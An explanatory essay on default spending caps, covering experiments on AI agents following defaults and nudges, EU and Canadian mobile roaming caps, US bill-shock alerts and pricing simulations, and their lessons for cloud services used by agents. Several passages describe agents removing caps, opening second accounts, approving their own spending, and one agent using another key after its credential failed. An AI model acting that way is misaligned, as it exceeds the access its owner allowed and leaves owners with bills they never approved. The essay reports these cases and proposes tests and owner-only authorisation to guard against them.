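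Most models accepted the default readily even when another basket was better. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them how people had played, did not solve the problem. Cherep and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human feedback to go along with suggestions, but they did not test this.

Following the default was often a good choice because the default basket held the most prizes. When no default was offered, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, worse than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random, because it used too many points looking inside the baskets. With a default, it averaged about 180, slightly more than people did. A default can therefore help a weak agent a great deal if it is chosen well, but could do as much damage if it is chosen badly.

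Those models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to buy six products, choosing between two options for each. In one version of the shop, one option was already selected. Half of the agents saw one set of products preselected and half saw the other, so agents that ignored the default would pick the preselected product about 50% of the time.

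| Version of the shop | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents a little less likely to keep the preselected product, mainly in the larger models, but more likely to follow other customers' ratings. By the formula above, the effect of preselection has a d of about 1.3 without reasoning and 1.0 with it, compared with 0.68 for people. That comparison is rough because the human studies covered many kinds of decision and the agents had little reason to prefer one tomato product over another. An instruction to find the cheapest tomatoes might have overridden the default.

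The satisfaction ratings suggest that agents may remove the spending cap if documentation and forum posts say most developers do, and more reasoning might not prevent this. Providers have some control over this risk because they write much of the documentation themselves.

Neither experiment tested what happens when a default blocks an agent's task. An agent could keep a preselected product and still finish its shopping, but a spending cap can stop an agent halfway through its work. An agent that kept the cap when it opened the account might still remove it after the first error, much as the PocketOS agent used another key when its own credential didn't work.

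Researchers could test how agents respond to default spending caps by giving them a cloud account with a default cap and a task that costs more than the cap allows. They could then count how many agents ask the owner for more money, how many stop, and how many remove the cap or open a second account. Repeating the test with a cap that only the owner can lift would show whether locking the cap prevents the overspending or just leads agents to spend the money elsewhere.

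## Mobile spending caps in the European Union and Canada

Mobile operators in the EU and Canada have to stop charging for some data once the bill reaches a set amount, unless the customer agrees to pay more. Overdraft alerts, by contrast, leave the account open. Willison wants cloud companies to offer a limit much like the mobile one. Nearly every EU operator that answered a regulators' survey had introduced the mobile limit on time. In Canada, fewer people now report surprisingly high bills than when the caps began, though larger data plans probably explain much of the decline.

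### How the EU limit works

Roaming means using a phone on another operator's network, usually abroad. The foreign network charges the customer's home operator, which adds the cost to the customer's bill. In 2010, the EU limited spending on roaming data in two steps:

- **From 1 March**, operators had to offer a monthly limit, free of charge, to customers who wanted one.
- **From 1 July**, they had to apply a limit of about €50 before VAT to everyone who had not chosen a different one.

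The operator notifies the customer at 80% of the limit and again at 100%, when it also explains how to continue the service. If the customer doesn't respond, the operator stops providing the service and charging for it.

In September 2010, BEREC, the body that brings together the EU's telecoms regulators, surveyed operators about the new rules (BEREC, 2011). It received 113 responses, and nearly all the operators said they had applied the default limit by the deadline. One was two months late in applying the cut-off to business customers, and refunded charges above €50 only to those who complained. Operators had a reason to say they had complied, but many admitted to delays and technical problems.

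One problem was metering delay, because the home operator could not count usage until the foreign network reported it. Some operators therefore sent the first notice at 60%, 70% or 75% of the limit.

They couldn't simply bill the overshoot, as Google does with its spend caps, because the law required them to guarantee that spending would not exceed the limit without the customer's explicit consent. BEREC describes several ways in which operators absorbed the cost:

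- One stopped billing at €50 but left the connection on, and slowed it after a further 30 megabytes.
- Another gave customers an hour of free data after the 100% notice, for the first six months.
- A company that could not monitor usage in real time set a €250 limit for its business customers and charged nothing beyond it.

One operator also wanted an agreement between networks for faster access to usage records, which would have shortened the metering delay.

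### Customers the EU limit did not suit

BEREC did not report how many customers opted out. Operators offered alternative caps ranging from €9 to €500 a month, most of them above €50. That may mean customers wanted higher caps, or that operators preferred to sell them more data.

Many operators said €50 was too low for business customers, who could lose their connection during important work. Some let a company's contract manager control the limit for all its employees. At one operator, employees received the notices but could not opt out or approve more spending themselves.

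Some prepaid customers complained about the limit. They could already spend only what they had paid in advance, so they did not understand why the operator cut them off and made them opt in again. One operator decided that building the limit for prepaid customers was too expensive and stopped selling them roaming data.

The hardest case was a SIM card inside a machine, such as a vehicle tracker. Nobody sees the notice, so the machine goes offline when it reaches the limit. Operators recommended unlimited tariffs for these customers or discussed opting out with them, and one said these customers preferred to have no limit. An AI agent, unlike a vehicle tracker, can read the notice and reply. That could prevent an unnecessary outage, but the agent might also approve its own spending.

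### The EU rule now in force

The EU extended the limit in 2012 to roaming outside its borders. Its current roaming regulation, adopted in 2022, keeps the €50 default and the notices at 80% and 100%. The limit matters less within the EU now because customers have mostly paid domestic prices when travelling between member countries since June 2017, but it is still useful in countries where data is expensive.

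However, the limit does not apply outside the EU if the foreign network doesn't let the home operator monitor usage in real time. The exception is understandable because an operator can't stop spending it can't see, but it removes the protection where the metering delay is longest. A similar exception for cloud services could have left the DN42 operator unprotected. A better rule would make the provider cover charges above the limit, as some European operators did voluntarily.

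### The UK's limit on request

The UK has a weaker rule for ordinary phone bills. Since October 2018, the Digital Economy Act 2017 has required operators to offer customers a bill limit when they take out or renew a contract. Customers choose the amount, and there is no limit by default.

It is unclear how many customers have set a spending cap. A law that requires companies to offer a cap still leaves them a lot of control over how many people accept it. Take-up could be as low as it was for optional overdraft alerts if the operator only mentions the cap on a web page, and much higher if it requires every customer to accept or decline.

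### Canada's caps and the family-plan dispute

Canada's telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), created the Wireless Code in 2013. It requires operators to suspend excess data charges once they reach $50 a month and data roaming charges once they reach $100 a month, unless the customer expressly agrees to pay more. (Dollar amounts here and in the rest of this section are Canadian.) The Code protects individuals and small businesses. It applied to new contracts from December 2013 and to all contracts from June 2015.

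The Code did not specify how the caps worked when several people shared a plan. This omission became one of the most contentious issues in the CRTC's *Review of the Wireless Code* (2017). By 2016, 30% of Canadians with a wireless plan had a family plan, and some plans let the customer add up to nine other users or devices.

The first dispute was over who could consent to extra charges. Some operators sent the notice to the phone using the data and accepted consent from whoever was holding it, so a parent could receive a bill for charges a child had approved. Many account holders told the CCTS, the independent body that handles complaints about Canadian telecoms companies, that they had never consented. The CCTS concluded that only the account holder could consent, and consumer groups and the operator Videotron agreed.

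Bell Canada, Rogers, Telus and the industry's trade association disagreed, arguing that anyone who signs up for a shared plan implicitly accepts responsibility for the actions of its users, including children. They also said that letting the people using the phones approve charges was particularly important for small businesses. Another operator, Eastlink, suggested a compromise in which account holders could expressly share the power to consent.

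The second dispute was over whether the caps applied to each device or to the whole account. Some operators applied a separate cap to each device, while others multiplied the cap by the number of devices on the account. A family with five phones could therefore run up $250 in excess data charges and $500 in roaming charges before the operator stopped either. Telus argued that some customers, such as small businesses, might reach a single account-wide cap too quickly.

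The CRTC mostly sided with the customers who pay the bills:

- The caps apply to the whole account, at a combined $50 for excess data and $100 for data roaming.
- By default, only the account holder can agree to go over them.
- The account holder can authorise other users to consent, and can later withdraw that permission.
- If there is a complaint, the operator has to prove that the account holder knowingly and expressly gave the permission.
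- Operators should tell everyone on the plan when it reaches a cap, unless the account holder has decided otherwise.

The compromise addresses most of the small-business objection, because an owner can authorise a trusted employee in advance. Telus's concern about the size of the cap remains, since a business with ten phones has the same $50 limit as a person with one.

Spending limits have also multiplied in the EU. BEREC notes that the network identifies each SIM card as a separate subscription, so operators applied the limit to each one. Five SIM cards on one family's plan would allow up to €250 of roaming charges a month.

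### Agents that can raise their owner's limit

An agent that can raise its owner's spending limit is in much the same position as a child using a phone that a parent pays for. The provider tells the agent that it has reached the limit, the agent approves more spending, and the owner gets the bill. This could happen in Stripe Projects, for example.

Stripe's terms, which make users responsible for everything their agents buy, resemble the operators' argument about implied responsibility. The CRTC rejected the operators' argument for shared phone plans because it exposed account holders to large bills they had not approved. The same reasoning applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, because a parent knows the child and can take the phone away.

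Under rules like the CRTC's, an agent could raise a limit only if its owner had expressly authorised it, and the provider would have to prove that authorisation in a dispute. A log of a valid key being used would be poor proof, since the agent may hold the same key. The provider would need a record of a step that only the owner could complete. One EU operator used a simple version of such a step, requiring customers who paid by the megabyte to enter a four-digit PIN before they could spend more than €300 on roaming data.

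The CRTC also held that an operator cannot obtain express consent through a default term or by requiring customers to opt out. It banned operators from making customers waive their rights under the Code to get service. A similar ban for cloud services would stop a provider from putting advance consent to unlimited charges in its sign-up terms, which matters when an agent can accept those terms without showing them to anyone.

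The caps on a Canadian family's phones used to add up, until the CRTC ruled that the cap applies to the account of the person who pays. Stripe's separate limits for each provider add up in much the same way, and so do caps on each agent if an agent can create more agents.

### What happened to bill shock in Canada

Since 2014, the CRTC has commissioned regular surveys that ask people whether they have had a surprisingly high phone bill in the past year. In spring 2014, 28% said yes. The figure fell to 21% in late 2016, rose to 25% in 2019 (CRTC, 2019), and was down to 17% in a later survey (CRTC, 2023). It was also 17% in the latest survey, based on interviews with 3,151 people in November and December 2025 (CRTC, 2026).

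The share of people who had complained about their wireless service also fell, from 26% in 2014 to 17% in late 2016 and 15% in the latest survey.

The early fall is the best evidence for the caps, because it came as the Code spread from new contracts to all contracts. The drop of seven percentage points is also larger than chance would normally produce in surveys of more than 1,000 people each. But the Code introduced much more than the caps. For example, it required clearer contracts, which could have made bills less surprising.

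The later changes are harder to attribute to the caps, which stayed at $50 and $100 throughout. Multiplying the share of customers with bill shock by the share who blamed excess data gives a rough estimate of how many had the problem the $50 cap addresses. The table includes figures from the CRTC's *Wireless Code Public Opinion Research* (2020) and the CRTC (2024).

| Survey | Customers with bill shock | Share of them who blamed excess data | Customers with bill shock from excess data | Customers with other bill shock |
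|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 21% | 48% | 10% | 11% |
| 2019 | 25% | 56% | 14% | 11% |
| 2020 | 22% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 2023 | 17% | 33% | 6% | 11% |
| 2024 | 18% | 24% | 4% | 14% |

Until 2023, the share of customers who had bill shock from other causes stayed at about 11%, and nearly all the change came from excess data. Bill shock from excess data rose between 2016 and 2019, when the cap was already in force, and then fell by more than two-thirds.

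Changes in phone plans fit this timing better than the cap does. By 2019, 83% of wireless plans included data, up from 70–76% in earlier years, so more people could exceed an allowance. The share of data plans that were unlimited rose from 9% in 2019 to 21% in 2022. Allowances also grew, and the pandemic probably kept many people at home on Wi-Fi. In the latest survey, 86% of customers had paid no excess data fees in the past year, compared with about half in 2019.

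### Why so many charges were above $50

According to the CRTC, 66% of people with bill shock in the 2020 survey reported unexpected charges above $50. This could mean the cap was failing, but there are several other possible explanations.

Only half of these customers gave excess data as the main reason. Others blamed roaming, which has a higher cap, or long-distance calls, billing errors and set-up fees, which have no cap. But charges outside the $50 cap can't be the whole explanation. If 50% blamed excess data and 66% reported charges above $50, at least 16% must have done both.

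The survey's lowest category was "less than $50" and the next was $50 to $100. The second category would include customers whose operator suspended charges at exactly $50, as well as those who paid sales tax on top of a $50 charge. More than half of the 66% were in this category, which is easily enough to account for the overlap. The 66% may therefore include many customers for whom the cap worked.

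About 30% of people with bill shock had unexpected charges above $100. If all of them had problems other than excess data, three in five of the customers with other problems would have been charged that much. That share seems high for a group that includes people charged set-up fees, so some customers had probably agreed to pay more for data, perhaps without understanding the price. The survey had no question about how many had agreed, so it cannot confirm this.

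The gap in bill shock between family and individual plans barely changed after the 2017 ruling. In 2016, 28% of people on shared plans and 19% of those on individual plans reported bill shock. In 2019, just over a year after the new rules took effect, the figures were 31% and 23%. If unauthorised consent by family members had been a major cause of bill shock, the ruling should have narrowed the gap. Larger families also use more data and have more lines that can run up unexpected charges, which may explain most of the gap. Operators may also have been slow to comply.

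The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence that the cap failed. It does show that people can still find a bill shocking when a cap works as intended, because an unexpected $50 is a lot on a phone bill. In 2019, 28% of customers with limited data reported bill shock, as did 20% of those with unlimited data, even though the latter could not incur data overage fees. That survey included only 98 customers with unlimited data, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

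### The new notice for roaming charges

As excess data became less of a problem, roaming became relatively more important. By 2025, international travel was the most common reason for bill shock, at 25%, according to the trade news site Cartt.ca.

The CRTC's *Enhancing customer notifications* (April 2026) requires operators to send another notice when roaming data charges reach $50, half the cap. The rule takes effect on 13 April 2027. The notice must go to both the account holder and the person using the phone, and must explain other available roaming options.

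This notice may be more useful than the early warnings in the overdraft experiments, because a traveller who has spent $50 in two days can buy a cheaper package for the rest of the trip. Notifying the account holder also helps, since they may be at home while a teenager is abroad with the phone. A cloud provider could similarly notify an agent's owner as well as the agent.

The CRTC also confirmed that the $100 cap covers daily roaming packages, after customers complained about package bills above that amount. A package that cost $15 a day, for example, would reach the cap on the seventh day. Each daily fee is small and predictable, but customers can still lose track of the total. An agent that subscribes to many cheap services creates the same problem.

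### What the evidence cannot show

Neither the EU nor Canada had a control group. The EU applied its limit to every customer who had not chosen another, so nobody can compare similar customers with and without it. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2011)870* (2011), the retail price of roaming data also fell by about 15% in the year to mid-2010, before the default took effect, so bill shock might have declined even without a limit.

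Canada has regular surveys but no baseline from before the Code, which already applied to new contracts when the first survey took place in spring 2014. The survey methods also changed. The 2019 and 2020 samples were not fully random, and the later surveys let people give more than one reason for bill shock.

The surveys measure surprise rather than money lost, so a customer who expected a $40 bill and received one for $90 counts the same as one who received a bill for $1,000. The surveys also don't measure the harm caps cause, such as when a traveller loses access to maps in an unfamiliar city or a small business can't take an order.

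The mobile rules are good evidence that companies can introduce default caps for millions of people, but they can't show how much those people saved. A cloud provider could get much better evidence by giving a random half of its new accounts a default cap before extending it to the rest. It could then compare runaway bills, refunds and outages in the two groups, much as UK banks did with overdraft alerts.

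### The case for legal requirements

The strongest argument for a law is that it protects even customers who never thought about roaming charges. EU operators had to give every customer without a limit some protection within a year of the regulation taking effect. Operators earned money from roaming charges, so many might not have done this voluntarily. The CRTC's surveys suggest that customers can benefit from the rules without knowing about them. Only 14% of Canadians in the latest survey remembered hearing anything about the regulator's consumer codes.

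A law can also give customers an independent body to settle disputes, as the CCTS does in Canada. The family-plan problem arose because operators interpreted an unclear rule in their own favor, and the CCTS could overrule them. Operators pay it a fee for every complaint, and in 2016 they compensated customers in 74% of the cases it handled. A customer whose agent runs up a cloud bill usually has to ask the provider for a refund and accept its decision.

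Operators in Europe told BEREC that the rules were expensive and too detailed. One said that implementing them had taken a substantial part of its development resources for 12 months and delayed work it had planned for years. It wanted at least one or two years to prepare. Others thought regulators should set the goal and let companies decide how to meet it, including when to send notices. These companies had an interest in lighter rules, but the rules did cause problems, and some prepaid customers lost roaming data altogether as a result.

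A fixed cap would be a bigger problem for cloud services than for phones. Most people's phone bills fall within a fairly narrow range, but one cloud customer may spend $15 a month and another $6 million. Even for phones, Italy's regulator set separate limits of €50 a month for consumers and €150 for businesses. Canada's Code excludes medium and large businesses unless an employee has to pay some of the charges.

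A law for cloud services could follow Canada in covering only individuals and small businesses. It could require a default cap, make the provider pay for any overshoot, and allow only the account owner to raise the cap. The default cap could depend on the account's usual spending, but the law would need to set a maximum multiple of that spending. Otherwise, a provider could comply by giving a customer who spends $15 a month a default cap of $100,000.

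The law should also define services by how they charge, not by what the provider calls them. Some Canadian operators sold "prepaid" plans that kept working after the balance ran out and billed the customer later. In 2017, the CRTC extended the caps to any plan that could do this. Prepaid AI model credit with automatic top-up is similar, because the customer pays in advance but has no firm limit on total spending.

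In Canada, the CRTC's *Harmonizing the consumer protection codes* (2026) proposes merging the regulator's four codes for phone, internet and television services into one, with a hearing to begin on 30 November. The CRTC credits the codes with reducing unexpectedly high bills. To cut paperwork, it has suspended operators' compliance reports on the Wireless Code until it reaches a decision, so it has less information about whether operators apply the caps correctly.

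## Mobile usage alerts in the United States and their effect on prices

Since April 2013, most American mobile carriers have alerted customers to extra charges under a voluntary agreement. Unlike operators in the EU and Canada, they don't have to stop charging at a set amount. A company that earns less from customers' mistakes may raise its other prices, and economists have used the agreement to study this problem, which would also arise with default spending caps. One simulation predicts that alerts leave the average customer $33 a year worse off, while another predicts that customers and carriers both gain.

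### How carriers agreed to send alerts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, announced an estimate, based on a survey of mobile users, that 30 million people, or one in six, had experienced bill shock. It proposed requiring carriers to alert customers when they approached and reached their monthly limits. RCR Wireless News' *RCA, RTG blast FCC proposal on 'bill shock'* reports that CTIA, the industry association, questioned the survey, and that rural and regional carriers objected to the cost of changing their billing systems.

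In October 2011, the FCC accepted a voluntary agreement with CTIA instead of adopting the rule. Carriers promised alerts for calls, texts, data and international roaming, with two of the four due by 17 October 2012 and the rest by 17 April 2013. The alerts are free and automatic (Consumer Reports, 2012), so they work as a default. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wireless carriers agree to customer alerts* (2011), the FCC said it would return to rule-making if the voluntary approach failed, a policy its chairman, Julius Genachowski, called "trust, but verify".

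Free Press complained in *Consumers Need Real Protection from Bill Shock* (2011) that the FCC could not enforce the agreement. Even so, carriers serving about 97% of wireless customers met the final deadline, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Marks Milestone in Effort to Eliminate 'Bill Shock'* (2013). The threat of a rule was therefore enough to get alerts to nearly all customers within 18 months. A customer who misses an alert still pays the charges, so the FCC overstated the effect when it described these customers as "protected from bill shock".

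### The $33 estimate

Most phone plans in the early 2000s had a monthly fee, an allowance of minutes and a price for each extra minute. The bill was:

Bill = F + p × max(q − A, 0)

F is the monthly fee, A is the allowance, q is the number of minutes used and p is the price of an extra minute. Suppose a plan includes 120 minutes and charges 60 cents for each extra one. A customer who has used 130 minutes but thinks they have used only 100 already owes $6 on top of the monthly fee and is likely to keep calling.

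Grubb and Osborne (2015) estimated how alerts would affect such customers in *Cellular Service Demand*. They used the bills of 1,366 students at an American university from August 2002 to July 2004 and the prices of plans the students could have chosen (Grubb and Osborne, 2011, *Cellular service demand*, slide presentation). Michael Grubb later worked on the UK overdraft experiments too.

In Grubb and Osborne's model, students pick a plan based on how much they expect to call. During the month, they make only the calls that seem worth the possible charge. They then learn from each bill and may switch plans. Grubb and Osborne inferred students' expectations from the plans they chose and compared these with how much the students actually called.

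The students were inattentive, meaning they lost track of their usage. They were also overconfident, in that they underestimated how much their calling would vary from month to month. Someone who expects to use between 90 and 110 minutes will be comfortable with a 120-minute plan, but will often exceed it if the true range is 40 to 160. Overconfidence cost students an average of $76 a year.

Grubb and Osborne then simulated alerts. If prices stay the same, an alert helps customers because they can skip less important calls once the allowance runs out. But the carriers in the simulation respond by raising monthly fees, reducing the number of included minutes and lowering some of the charges for extra minutes. After these changes, average consumer welfare (the value customers get from the service minus what they pay) is $33 a year lower than without alerts. The University of Toronto's *Would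 you stop that download* (2015) explains that the higher fees can cancel out what customers save.

The size of this loss is uncertain. The estimate was about $25 a year in Grubb and Osborne's October 2011 draft, about $2 in a 2013 version, and $33 in the published article. The students also all used one carrier. Without overconfidence, the alerts would have had little or no effect, so the result may not apply to customers who forecast their usage well.

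### How a higher fee shifts the cost

A hypothetical carrier has 100 customers, who each pay $40 a month. Eighty stay within their allowance, and the other 20 lose track of their usage and pay an extra $30 each. Alerts reduce that $30 to $10, so the carrier loses $400 a month. If it recovers the money by raising everyone's fee by $4, the 80 customers pay $4 more a month than before and the other 20 pay $16 less.

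| Customers | Bill without alerts | Bill with alerts, same fee | Bill with alerts, higher fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 who stay within the allowance | $40 | $40 | $44 |
| 20 who lose track | $70 | $50 | $54 |
| Average | $46 | $42 | $46 |

The careful customers now pay $4 more because they no longer benefit from other people's mistakes, while the forgetful ones still save $16. Many people would consider this fairer, even though the average bill is unchanged.

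Average welfare can still fall. A customer who values the service at $42 would pay $40 for it but cancels when the fee rises to $44. The forgetful customers also make fewer calls, which offsets part of their $16 saving. However, competition may prevent the carrier from raising its fee by the full $4.

### When alerts are likely to help

*Consumer Inattention and Bill-Shock Regulation* (Grubb, 2015) finds that, in theory, whether rules like these help depends on how well customers understand themselves and how strongly companies compete.

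Some customers know that they lose track of their usage. If they also differ in how much they expect to use, alerts reduce total welfare (customers' and carriers' combined) in fairly competitive markets. Grubb (2012) explains that this happens because carriers can use surprise fees to charge different customers different amounts. For example, a heavy user who knows she loses track might buy a large plan rather than risk surprise fees on a cheap plan with a small allowance. If alerts make the cheap plan safe for her, the carrier may raise that plan's price or reduce its allowance to keep her on the large one, which gives light users a worse deal.

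Alerts work better when some customers pay attention and others don't realise that they will lose track. Total welfare then rises, and customers can benefit even after companies change their prices. Grubb's *Selected Articles on Regulation and Cellular Phone Bill Shock* gives low-balance alerts from banks as a likely example.

 

Cloud customers could fall into either group. A hobbyist who gives an agent an unrestricted key probably doesn't expect to lose track of its spending, while a company with a finance team may watch its bill closely. That mixture resembles the case in which alerts help. But people may also underestimate how much an agent's costs vary between tasks, the same kind of overconfidence that Grubb and Osborne found in students.

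### A simulation that reversed its result

The economist Lai Jiang studied the same agreement in *An Empirical Model of the Effect of “Bill Shock” Regulation* (2014), using phone bills from across the United States in 2000 and 2001. Jiang predicted that alerts would lead carriers to raise monthly fees by 39–45% and cut the price of extra minutes by 57–63%. Light users would lose and heavy users would gain. Most customers would be worse off, although total consumer welfare would rise by 2%.

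A later version, *An Empirical Model of the Effects of “Bill Shock” Regulation* (Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah, 2022), reversed the earlier prediction about monthly fees and predicted that carriers would lower them.

| | 2014 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fees | Up 39–45% | Down |
| Price of extra minutes | Down 57–63% | Down |
| Minutes included | Held constant | Down |
| Households with a mobile plan | Down from 55% to 48% | Up from 41 million to 49 million |
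| Consumer welfare | Up 2% | Up 6.6% |
| Carriers' profit | Almost unchanged | Up $175 million a month |

Carriers in the 2022 version can also change the allowance. They cut it by a larger percentage than the monthly fee, so each included minute costs more even though the plan looks cheaper. Customers then deliberately buy more extra minutes, at a lower price. The average household's extra minutes rise from 6 to 37 a month.

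Chen and colleagues estimate that if carriers could not change their prices, alerts would be worth $53 million a month to customers, or about $1.29 per subscribing household, and carriers would lose $117 million a month. The price changes more than double customers' gain in this study, whereas in Grubb and Osborne's study they turn customers' gain into a loss.

The 2022 version is more realistic than the 2014 one, but it assumes that customers judge their usage correctly on average. Chen and colleagues checked what would happen if customers typically used 10% more or less than they thought, and customers and carriers still gained. Misjudging average usage is a different mistake from overconfidence, so the check doesn't settle the disagreement with Grubb and Osborne.

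It is also odd that carriers needed pressure from the FCC if alerts would make them so much money. Perhaps carriers gain only when they all offer alerts, but Chen and colleagues didn't simulate one carrier offering them alone.

All of these studies simulate alerts in the market of 2000 to 2004, and none measures what carriers charged after April 2013. Unlimited plans had become more common by then, so fewer customers had extra charges to avoid. The studies are good evidence that price changes can matter as much as the alerts, but weak evidence about whether customers end up better off.

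### How much cloud prices might rise

These results apply only indirectly to cloud services and AI models, which are priced differently. A phone carrier that charges 60 cents for an extra minute may spend much less to provide it. A cloud provider usually charges the same for an unintended hour of server time as for an intended one, and has to supply the server either way. When a cap prevents the unintended hour, the provider loses the revenue but may also avoid some of the cost.

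If the provider wants to keep its profit unchanged, a rough formula for the price increase it needs is:

Price increase = U(1 − f − c) / R

- U is the list price of the unintended usage that the cap prevents.
- f is the share of those charges that the provider would have refunded.
- c is the cost of supplying the usage, as a share of its price.
- R is the revenue from intended usage.

This assumes that customers don't change their intended usage. Providers don't normally publish U, so the example uses invented figures of $100 million for R and $5 million for U.

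| Type of charge | Cost of supply | Refunded | Profit lost to the cap | Price increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure penalty fee | 0% | 0% | $5 million | 5% |
| Metered usage | 60% | 0% | $2 million | 2% |
| Metered usage, some refunds | 60% | 30% | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| Metered usage, large refunds | 60% | 71% | None; profit rises by $1.55 million | None |

In the last row, the provider gains from preventing accidents. That row assumes a 71% refund, the share of the DN42 bill that AWS forgave. However, supplying servers that would otherwise sit idle costs very little. If it cost 10% of the bill, the provider would still make 19 cents on every dollar billed after the refund.

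In Jiang's 2014 simulation, alerts reduced payments for extra minutes by $335 million a month, about 17% of the industry's revenue, before carriers changed their prices. Cloud providers would face the same pressure to change prices only if they earned a similar share of their revenue from accidental usage. That seems unlikely for a provider whose revenue comes mostly from large companies, but more plausible for a small service with many inattentive customers.

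Some software plans, such as Prisma's $49 plan, resemble phone plans in adding charges for heavy use. A provider with this kind of plan could respond to a default cap as the simulated carriers did, by changing the monthly fee, the allowance and the price of extra usage. A provider that charges only by the hour or the token would have to raise its unit price, and the heaviest users would pay most of the increase. Large customers can often negotiate or move elsewhere, so the provider might instead raise prices mainly for small customers, the ones the cap is meant to protect.

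### Whether providers would offer caps anyway

Fear of large bills gives providers a reason to offer caps. Chen and colleagues find that many phone customers used much less than their allowance because they feared going over it. With alerts and unchanged prices, total calling rose by 26%. Carriers earned nothing from extra minutes within the allowance and had to pay to supply them. A cloud provider charges for every additional hour, so it should benefit more from customers who feel safe enough to use the service.

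If intended and unintended usage are equally profitable and the provider gives no refunds, it breaks even on a cap once the cap attracts as much intended usage as the unintended usage it prevents. In the example, that would be $5 million of new business, or 5% growth. A provider that gives refunds would need less new business.

This may help explain why AWS and Google introduced caps without a law requiring them. But an optional cap already attracts customers who worry about their bills, because they can turn it on. Making it the default mainly protects people who haven't thought about the risk, and they are unlikely to choose a provider because of its caps. A provider that earns money from their accidents therefore has a reason to offer a cap but leave it off by default.

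Large refunds weaken that reason, and so would a rule that providers must pay for any spending above the cap. Bad publicity could also weaken it, since a story about an $82,000 bill may scare away customers who would never have had such an accident.

A randomised trial of default caps, similar to the UK overdraft experiments, would not reveal their full effect on prices. If a provider gives half of its new accounts a cap but charges everyone the same prices, any price increase affects both halves equally. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing providers that introduce default caps with similar providers that don't, using prices from before and after the change. The comparison would need to include free allowances and discounts, because a provider could make up for lost revenue by cutting those without changing its listed prices.
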